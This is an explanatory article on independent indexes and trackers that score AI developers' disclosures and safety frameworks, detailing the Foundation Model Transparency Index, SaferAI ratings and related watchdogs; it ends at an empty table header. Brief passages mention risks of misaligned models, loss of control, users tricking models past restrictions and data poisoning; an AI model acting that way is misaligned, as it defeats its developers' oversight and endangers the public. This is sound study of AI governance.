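# Independent indexes and trackers of AI developers' disclosures and policy changes

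## What are these indexes and trackers, and what do they watch?

Independent indexes and trackers of AI developers are projects run from outside the companies. They score how much a developer discloses, grade its safety policies, check whether it kept its public promises, or record changes to its policy documents. The oldest of those described here began in October 2023. Their operators include university researchers, nonprofits, a commercial subscription service and one person working without funding. The projects focus on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build some of the most capable models available.

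In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, academics score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Because the score measures disclosure, a company can lose points by no longer describing its training data, even if it handles the data as before, and can gain points by fully describing a poor practice.

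The 18-point fall in the average score partly reflects changes in the criteria and in which companies were scored. The researchers rewrote their 100 criteria between the two editions and, according to the project's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

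### The documents under watch

These indexes and trackers mostly use text that the companies wrote about themselves. Companies can change some types of document much more freely than others.

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, published with the model. The developer writes the card, picks the tests to report, can revise it, and decides which releases are new enough to need one. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model and told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that evaluations of an earlier model covered the update. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher suspects that the updated mode ran on an entirely new model, because Google released a new model with its own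 card a week later.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and documents from Naver, G42 and NVIDIA. Typically, the company names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve policies contain such thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

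All twelve frameworks also allow for revision, so the company that writes a framework and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold can change the wording afterwards. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though Gallagher argues that the law lets the companies decide what the framework contains.

Companies write usage policies that set out what customers may not do with a model. They can change a policy by issuing a version with a new effective date, as Anthropic did with one effective from 12 November 2026. Some companies also publish rules for how the model itself should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. A company can also give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each user's conversation. The company can rewrite this prompt overnight, and users normally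 cannot see it unless the company publishes it.

Signed pledges are different because no single company can reword them. The most important one here is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed then, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes three outcomes that signatories are to achieve: identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models; be accountable for developing and deploying them safely; and be suitably transparent about their approach to outsiders, including governments.

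Two of the detailed promises matter most. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. However, each signatory sets its own thresholds, and the commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. The pledge itself is fixed, but each company can change the framework it publishes to fulfil it. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

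### Four kinds of watchdog

A **transparency index** measures how much a company has made public, regardless of how good its practices are. The main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They published the first edition in October 2023, when ten companies averaged 37 points, the second in May 2024 and the third in December 2025. The third edition was still the latest when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered the index on 13 October 2026 in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

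In a **safety rating**, the operators judge how good developers' policies or practices are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index about twice a year since December 2024. In the fourth edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No fifth edition had appeared by early December 2026.

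SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, listing actions that companies could take to improve safety and scoring what they were doing. His launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unfunded and unaffiliated. He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 and announced that September that he was no longer maintaining the site, so its percentages describe the companies as they were in 2025.

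**Pledge checks** cover the narrower question of whether a company did what it signed up to do. On 19 February 2025, days after the Seoul deadline, The Midas Project (2025) published the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker and reported that most signatories had failed to meet every component of the promise. Such results go out of date quickly. For example, xAI, one of the companies named, issued a fuller framework in August 2025. Readers who want the current position have to compare the tracker with a newer list, such as METR's. METR does not grade the frameworks it lists, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes a note that listing a document is not an endorsement.

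A **change tracker** saves successive versions of a document and reports the differences. The Midas Project runs one called Watchtower, from which Gallagher drew her cases in spring 2026. It logs violations of safety policies as well as edits to them. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service, has wider coverage, with 59 AI platforms in autumn 2026. Its archive contains many privacy policies and terms of service, but safety documents are a small part of it.

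The same event can look quite different from each of these positions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pause commitment, the promise to stop development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A change tracker would log the revision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers treated it as a defect and asked Anthropic to reverse it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change, arguing that the old rules put Anthropic under great pressure to declare its models incapable of dangerous things. Someone checking compliance with the Seoul commitments would have to decide whether the new text still honours the clause about not developing a model at all. A transparency index would have little to record, because Anthropic published the new version openly.

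The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Project | Operator | Object | Unit of score | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Disclosure about each company's flagship model | Points out of 100 | Third, December 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Safety frameworks | Percentage | December 2025 study |
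| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety policies and practices | Letter grade | Fourth, July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Safety practices | Percentage | May 2025; unmaintained since September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Frameworks promised at Seoul | Grade per company | February 2025 report |
| Watchtower | The Midas Project | Changes to and violations of safety policies | None; logged entries | Continuous; in use in spring 2026 |
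| ConductAtlas | ConductAtlas | Policies of 59 AI platforms | None; severity label per change | Continuous; live in autumn 2026 |

### How a score comes about

The scoring projects go through much the same steps, and the operators make a judgement at each one.

The raters start with criteria, usually called indicators, and score each company on each one. The transparency researchers use 100, ranging from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 in six domains. One is existential safety, which covers a company's plan for AI that could threaten humanity. The institute included this domain while acknowledging that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. No company scored above D+ there. A rater with another view of the risk could reasonably leave the domain out, and the overall grades would rise.

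The choice of companies matters just as much. The transparency team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. SaferAI can rate only companies that have published a safety framework, so its study leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral. The AI Safety Index includes both and gives them an F for safety frameworks because they had published none.

The transparency researchers ask each company to prepare a report on its own practices. Only seven of the 13 did so for 2025, so the researchers compiled the material on the other six themselves, with some help from an AI agent that searched for documents people might have missed. The Future of Life Institute used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies it assessed answered.

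Indexes differ in how much their scoring relies on judgment. In the transparency index, each indicator is worth one point and the total is the score. The institute's reviewers give a letter grade for each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Two careful reviewers could disagree more about a letter grade than about whether a company has stated the size of its training data.

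Consulting the companies helps catch errors, but it also changes the scores. Wan and colleagues describe going back to companies so that they can clarify their practices and disclose more. In the 2024 edition, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Scores therefore depend partly on companies' willingness to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which probably lowered scores too. The Future of Life Institute consults companies before grading, through its questionnaire, and one of its 37 indicators is whether the company engaged with it.

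Last, the operators publish a dated edition. The 2025 transparency index took a year to produce, and the July 2026 safety grades leave out everything that happened after 3 June.

### What a change tracker does instead

A change tracker records edits to web pages, which does not require a standard of good practice. Its operators choose the pages, and software captures each one repeatedly, keeps every version, and logs any changes with a date. For example, a ConductAtlas (2026) record of 24 May gives the address of OpenAI's safety page, the capture date, and a link to earlier versions. It also includes a comparison of every sentence that OpenAI added, removed or modified, which only subscribers can open. ConductAtlas judged the edit to be a matter of formatting or clarity with no material effect.

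That last stage requires judgement, because a person or program has to decide whether an edit matters. Even if the label is wrong, the log is still useful, since readers can compare the two versions themselves. Readers can check a score only if its operators also publish the evidence behind it.

A tracker covers only the pages on its list, and it records nothing when a company changes its practice but not its wording. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that tests the models themselves. It queries them over time on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and content-moderation service, and on DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and found evidence that it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. A change in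 refusals is weaker evidence of a policy change than a saved page, because a model may start refusing a topic as a side effect of retraining, without anyone at the company having decided on a new policy.

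## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public. A company earns a point for each question it answers in enough detail, with no partial credit. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same questions, but the researchers wrote a new list for 2025, so the current method has been used for only one edition.

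### What the indicators ask

The researchers sort the indicators by the stage of a model's life. The 34 upstream indicators concern what goes into a model: the training data, the people who write or label some of it, the computing power and the money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, design, abilities and risks, and how the company releases it. The 36 downstream indicators concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, what the usage policy forbids and how the company handles reports of misuse.

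Each indicator comes with a short question, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and an invented answer that would pass. For the size of the training data, a sufficient answer is a figure in suitable units, broken down by type of data, such as text and images, and precise to one significant figure. The invented answer is three trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

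Every indicator counts equally, so a subject with more indicators has more influence on the score. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, while three cover its accountability (an oversight body, protection for whistleblowers, and commitments to governments). A company gets the same credit for naming its largest suppliers of licensed data as for releasing its model's weights for anyone to download. There is no neutral way to decide how much each subject should count, and a researcher who cared mostly about catastrophic risk would have chosen different indicators.

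A company can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. IBM told the researchers that it does not train its models on customers' prompts and that it had acquired no new human-written data. These statements earned five of the 12 points for data acquisition, because several indicators require details of practices that IBM does not have. The rule suits a measure of disclosure, since readers learn something from a plain denial, but it means that companies with the same practices can score differently.

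### One indicator worked through

Indicator 26 is about the energy a company used for the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model. According to the notes, the company should give a figure in units such as megawatt-hours, explain how it measured or estimated that figure, and say whether it covers one run or several.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM's energy estimate in full. IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of Nvidia H100 chip use by 700 watts, the power draw of one chip, and then by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other data-centre overheads, which gave about 757 megawatt-hours. The scorers awarded the point and noted that the method was clear. Readers can repeat the calculation and see that it covers the eight-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship in the index is Granite 3.3.

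IBM then multiplied its energy estimate by the average carbon intensity of American electricity to get 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and by its data centre's water use per kilowatt-hour to get 2.1 million litres of water. Energy, carbon and water are separate indicators, so the one estimate earned IBM three points.

A company that rents its chips from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used. Under the 2025 notes, it still gets the point for energy if it states what information it lacks and why, and Wan and colleagues expect it to name the party it relies on for that information. A similar rule covers secrecy clauses. IBM received the point for licensed-data payments even though its contract with Webhose, one of its data suppliers, forbids it to reveal what it pays. A company can therefore get the energy point without disclosing how much energy it used, and the public may learn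 only who has that figure.

The rule does not help a company that has the figure but prefers not to disclose it. Google declined to disclose its training compute, saying the number could help competitors reconstruct its approach. It also declined to report environmental effects, citing the lack of an industry-standard method. AI21 Labs, which rents its computing power, referred to its providers' sustainability programmes. Neither company earned the energy point.

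### From 23 invitations to 13 scores

The researchers wrote to 23 companies in late April 2025, after an advisory board and outside reviewers had checked the new indicators. Seven agreed to report on their own practices: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Seven others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company that stayed out said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a firm that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

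The researchers themselves compiled the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI because they considered these six companies too significant to leave out. All 13 reports are public in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Each covers one flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

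Companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. They could use the reports to disclose facts they had never published. For the other six, the researchers could use only what the companies had already put on their websites, in model cards and research papers, or in filings with regulators. A researcher who reads Chinese reviewed the Chinese documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

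### The AI agent experiment

The AI agent that helped the researchers with those six companies ran on Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. For each indicator, the agent could open PDFs and run up to ten web searches within the company's own sites. It returned the evidence it found, what was missing, and a provisional yes or no. The researchers kept the evidence and discarded the verdicts, so people decided every published score.

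They then compared the agent's findings with their own for each indicator. On average, the agent missed information they had found on eight indicators per company and found additional information on 13. The additions outnumbered the misses for five of the six companies and equaled them for Alibaba, at 16 each.

The agent's advantage came almost entirely from the downstream indicators, where the relevant facts are scattered across help pages and policy documents. It added information on nearly nine of these indicators per company. On the upstream indicators, it added information on only one indicator for every two companies and missed about three per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts are usually deep inside one or two long technical documents that need careful reading.

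The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and experts had to spend time sorting it. The comparison cannot show what both the agent and the experts missed, because nobody had a complete list of what the companies had published. But if experts can overlook something on 13 of 100 indicators, the low average score of 37 in 2023 may partly reflect information that the researchers did not find. That year they compiled every report by hand, and companies could correct the reports only afterwards.

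### Scoring and the right of reply

Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company, producing 1,300 pairs of judgements. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, up from about 85% in each earlier edition, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, each at the final average rate of 41%, would agree on about 52%.

Those 138 cases average between ten and eleven indicators per company, which is a reason to ignore small gaps in the ranking, such as the two points between Google and Amazon.

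The researchers then sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including the six that had not written a report, and gave them a week to reply. Many exchanges continued beyond that week by email and video call. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

Wan and colleagues do not say which companies the 9.71 average covers, but it probably covers only the seven that wrote their own reports. Scores are whole numbers, and no whole-number total divided by 13 gives 9.71, while 68 divided by seven does. If so, the average score of those seven companies rose from about 44 before the replies to about 54 afterwards.

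A gain of this kind can occur because a scorer had overlooked a document, because the company explained a vague sentence, or because it published something new. The average combines all three, though only the last adds much to what the public knows.

### The scores

The table gives the scores for all 13 companies, including their scores in the two earlier editions where they took part. Some of the earlier scores are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report between editions. The 2024 score for AI21 Labs is a range because Stanford CRFM says only that the company's score fell by less than ten points.

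| Company | 2025 report written by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Company | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 25 | 67–75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Researchers | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Company | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Company | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Company | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Researchers | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Company | 54 | 60 | 31 |
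| Alibaba | Researchers | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Researchers | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Researchers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Researchers | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

The top three companies average 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition, ten points above the best of 2024, and it raises the overall average. The other 12 companies average 36. Stanford's research centre has industry partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the scoring. IBM's answers and the scorers' reasons are public, so readers can check for bias.

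Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68, while the seven companies with both a consumer app and a service for developers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards before buying.

The researchers scored every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, except Microsoft. All five scores were between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

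### What companies keep to themselves

Companies reveal least about what goes into their models. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model itself and 17.8 of 36 downstream. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned three or fewer.

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data. Five indicators cover its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can access or rebuild it. Companies earned 15% of the available points on these indicators, and eight companies earned none. The next lowest scores were 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact on users and the economy, and 31% for how companies acquired training data.

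Only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on that indicator, although the indicator's notes mention the Associated Press as a reported supplier. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM and between $7 million and $8 million for Writer.

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported on a model's risks when they released it. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is.

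Companies were most open about documents that protect them or help their customers. All 13 companies published terms of use and a log of changes to the model. They earned 69% of the points for usage policies and 75% for the safeguards they offer to people who build on their models.

Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and companies that have spent heavily on chips may regard the details as a competitive secret. Wan and colleagues accept both explanations but argue that they don't explain why IBM answered every upstream question while others answered none. They conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. IBM is a weaker precedent than that suggests, because its $10 million model is small beside the flagships of the largest developers. Wan and colleagues also note that the models with the highest estimated training compute come from the most secretive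 developers. OpenAI or Google would probably give up more by answering the same questions.

Several companies now say openly that they will not disclose information for some indicators. Anthropic replied that the information is proprietary for 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33, and Google did so for 30. Google sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that someone could use details of its data sources to poison the data.

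### Did transparency fall?

The researchers announced the 2025 results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score fell from 58 to 40.69, but the two rounds were quite different, because the companies, the questions and who wrote the reports all changed.

Based on the published changes, the average score of the nine companies that took part in both years fell by five to six points, from about 55 to 49. The other 11 or 12 points of the overall fall come from companies joining or leaving. The five developers that dropped out after 2024, including Stability AI and the group behind the open BigCode project, had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

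Of those nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The other seven did so in both years, and their average score fell by less than two points. Some scores changed much more, with IBM's rising by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while Meta's fell by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54.1, compared with 25.0 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Without IBM, the first group still averages 47. One reason for the gap is that some facts, such as the organisation chart of the team that built the model, are rarely public until somebody asks for them. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own report scored a point.

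Secretive companies may also be less willing to take part. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as released code or a log of changes, which outside searchers would find anyway. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points and the others earned 3.5. So companies that stayed away do disclose somewhat less, but this gap is far smaller than the two-to-one difference in total scores, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from writing a report. Anthropic, a partial exception, wrote no report but engaged at length with the researchers' draft, and it outscored four companies that had written their own.

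The indicators changed even more than the companies. Of the 100 indicators for 2025, 55 are new, nine are unchanged, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. Stanford CRFM had said in the first edition that it would adjust the indicators as the technology developed, and some of the old ones had become too easy. One indicator used to accept any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, so a company could earn the point with phrases as broad as "text generation". The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in post-training, the stage after the main training run when a developer shapes how the model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies met it. The standard for reproducible evaluations is also stricter, because a company must now publish the code and prompts.

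Other changes made the test easier. Companies now have to list only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and the rule on missing information is new. Nobody has published an estimate of how many points a company with unchanged disclosures would have gained or lost from all the changes combined.

The earlier rise has a similar problem. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers and received 14 reports, and average scores rose by six or seven points in each of the three groups of indicators. Companies were answering the same 100 questions for a second time, and for the first time they could publish new information in their reports. That edition was probably the most favourable to companies of the three, so the other two look worse by comparison.

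Comparing companies' rankings within each year partly avoids this problem, because every company faces the same questions in a given edition. Among the six companies that have taken part in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from near the bottom to the top. Making the test harder for everyone would not by itself reverse their order.

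### Withdrawn information

The best evidence of a decline comes from indicators that stayed the same or nearly the same, such as the one for the size of the training data. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's report for the second edition, the notes specify suitable units, a breakdown by type of data and one significant figure, as they do in 2025. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

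AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing its compute and energy figures, which had been 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the behaviours that the company restricted in the model, but Meta published no such list and no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how the company enforced its usage policy, with automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans. Its documentation for o3 has much less on enforcement.

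In most of these cases the company did not delete anything. For example, the 2024 figures from AI21 Labs described an older model, Jurassic-2, and the company did not publish equivalent figures for its successor, Jamba. The public still knows less about the models people use now. One of the losses came from a change of product, as Mistral's 2024 flagship model had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not.

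A yes-or-no score can also miss a loss of detail. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, split about 60 to 40 between Nvidia and Google chips. AI21 Labs lost no point for the vaguer answer.

Wan and colleagues' examples show that some companies withdrew information, without measuring how much the industry withdrew overall. A fourth edition with the 2025 questions would allow the first fair comparison since 2024.

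### EleutherAI's critique

The first edition drew a long rebuttal within the month from people who build open models. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They published it through EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. Several of the four authors disclosed that they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index had scored. Lambert defined transparency on his own site as openness in good faith.

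EleutherAI's main objection was to the weighting. Machine-learning researchers consider a model transparent if anyone can obtain its weights, data and tests. By EleutherAI's count, releasing weights and data earned three of the 100 points, and a project that did everything researchers value could still score as low as 30. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, including half the available points for methods and basic model facts, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model.

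The authors also found scoring mistakes. The scorers had marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned its computing power, though the project's paper did report it, and had withheld points for restrictions on use that its licence spells out. More than ten questions made no sense for a free research model. One was how many people the model affected, but nobody monitors those who download it. The authors rescored BLOOM-Z at 85, when the top company that year had 54. An early version of their post overlooked a point that the index did give for releasing weights, and they corrected it.

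Some of these complaints no longer apply. EleutherAI pointed out that a small developer on rented machines might be unable to learn its energy use, and the 2025 rule on missing information addresses this. Research papers now count as evidence, and IBM earned a point for describing its data in one. The researchers also excluded nonprofit and academic developers from the 2025 edition, which removes the mismatch that hurt BLOOM-Z. They now describe the index as a measure of companies, which accepts much of the critics' argument. Lambert was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

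The weighting has moved slightly towards what the critics wanted. In 2025, seven of the 100 indicators cover the release of weights, data or code, or what outsiders would need to rebuild the data or repeat the company's tests. OpenAI's o3 earned no points for basic information about the model, while GPT-4 had earned half. But seven indicators is still a small share, and the one for outside access to data is lenient. IBM earned that point by naming an auditing firm and one of its own subsidiaries that can see its training data, which it does not release to the public.

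EleutherAI also objected that the index counted some topics several times, with separate questions for degrees of the same answer. The index still does this. For example, IBM earned three points from one energy estimate, and a company can earn separate points for listing its safeguards, matching them to risks, giving evidence that they work, and providing code to repeat the tests.

The critics wanted the researchers to treat disagreements between scorers as a measure of uncertainty and to publish how much each score changed after the companies replied. The 2025 paper reports the number of disagreements and the average and largest score increases, but each company still gets a single score with no margin of error.

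Lambert and colleagues' most serious prediction was that companies would game the index. They called it a mostly pay-to-win game, in which a firm with enough staff could write a paragraph for every question and climb the ranking without changing its conduct, while small developers fell behind. The results only partly support this. Amazon, Google and Meta can afford large staffs but scored between 31 and 41, well below the startups Writer and AI21 Labs. Scores seem to depend on how much effort a company chooses to make.

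The 2025 edition made it easier for companies to tailor their answers to the index, because the researchers supplied an example answer to each question for the first time. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples, but they include its chip-hours, its budget and the names of its suppliers, which few other companies have published. The questions are stricter than in 2023 and leave less room for filler.

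## How does SaferAI rate developers' safety frameworks?

SaferAI scores the commitments a developer makes in its safety framework. Precautions that the company takes but leaves out of the framework don't count, and breaking a written commitment doesn't lower the score. The standard comes from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have managed serious risks for decades. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and several colleagues adapted that practice to AI in a 2025 paper, which SaferAI turned into 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

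### What the criteria cover

The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

Under risk identification, the scorers look at which dangers a company tracks, whether it explains why it leaves others out, and whether it searches for unforeseen dangers. They also look for risk modelling, a step-by-step account of how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

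Risk analysis and evaluation starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept. Ideally this is a probability attached to a loss, such as a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. The company then needs key risk indicators, which measure the danger, usually through what the model can do, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work, for instance how often users trick the model into breaking its restrictions. It should decide in advance how strong the safeguards must be at each level of ability. If it cannot make them that strong, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

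Risk treatment covers safeguards against theft and misuse of the model, along with "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a capable model will not cause harm on its own. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them, and whether staff can report a breach without retaliation.

### From a framework's wording to a score

Scorers give a company one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the company does not mention the subject. A company gets 25% for partial attention with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. Scorers give a lower mark for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will".

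One criterion in the risk analysis dimension is whether the company has defined a risk tolerance, at least in words, for all its risks. According to the checklist, the company should state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, and describing a scenario is enough.

xAI's framework has a threshold for misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. That is a clear limit, but xAI also names loss of control over AI as a risk and sets no tolerance for it. The scorers gave xAI 50%. Meta got 75%, the highest mark, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in every domain it covers, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, and it attaches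 no acceptance criteria to the risk of a misaligned model because it regards those thresholds as exploratory.

Meta scores higher than xAI because the checklist rewards coverage of every domain. Someone who cared more about whether outsiders could tell that a company had crossed its limit might prefer xAI's limit, which is stated as a number of deaths, to Meta's, which is described through scenarios.

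Another criterion asks for a tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored more than 10% on it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Nearly every company also got zero for explaining how it sets its tolerance. When the scorers combined all these criteria, Meta's 75% fell to 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, and xAI's 50% fell to 13%.

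### How the weights combine

Each score is a weighted average of the scores for its subcriteria. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (July 2025), a scoring sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, lists the weights. Anthropic scored 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying exclusions, which count equally, so it received 30% for classifying known risks. The risk identification score is weighted 40% for classifying known risks, 20% for searching for unknown risks and 40% for risk modelling.

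These weights determine how much one judgement affects a company's overall score. Raising the mark for justifying exclusions by 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%, would add 1.25 points. The same increase for naming an owner for each risk would add only about 0.4 points, according to the weights in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the latest study, so changing one judgement could reverse their order.

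One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This procedure doesn't produce a rate of agreement between scorers, unlike the transparency index, where two people score each indicator independently. However, the team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

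### Three rounds of results

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a five-point scale. Chow reported at the time, in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, that xAI got the lowest rating. According to SaferAI's own account, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, every company was still far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above four.

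The second round came out on 17 July 2025 and used the 65 criteria and the percentage scale. Semafor reported the results under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

The December 2025 study extended the same approach to all twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit.

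| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
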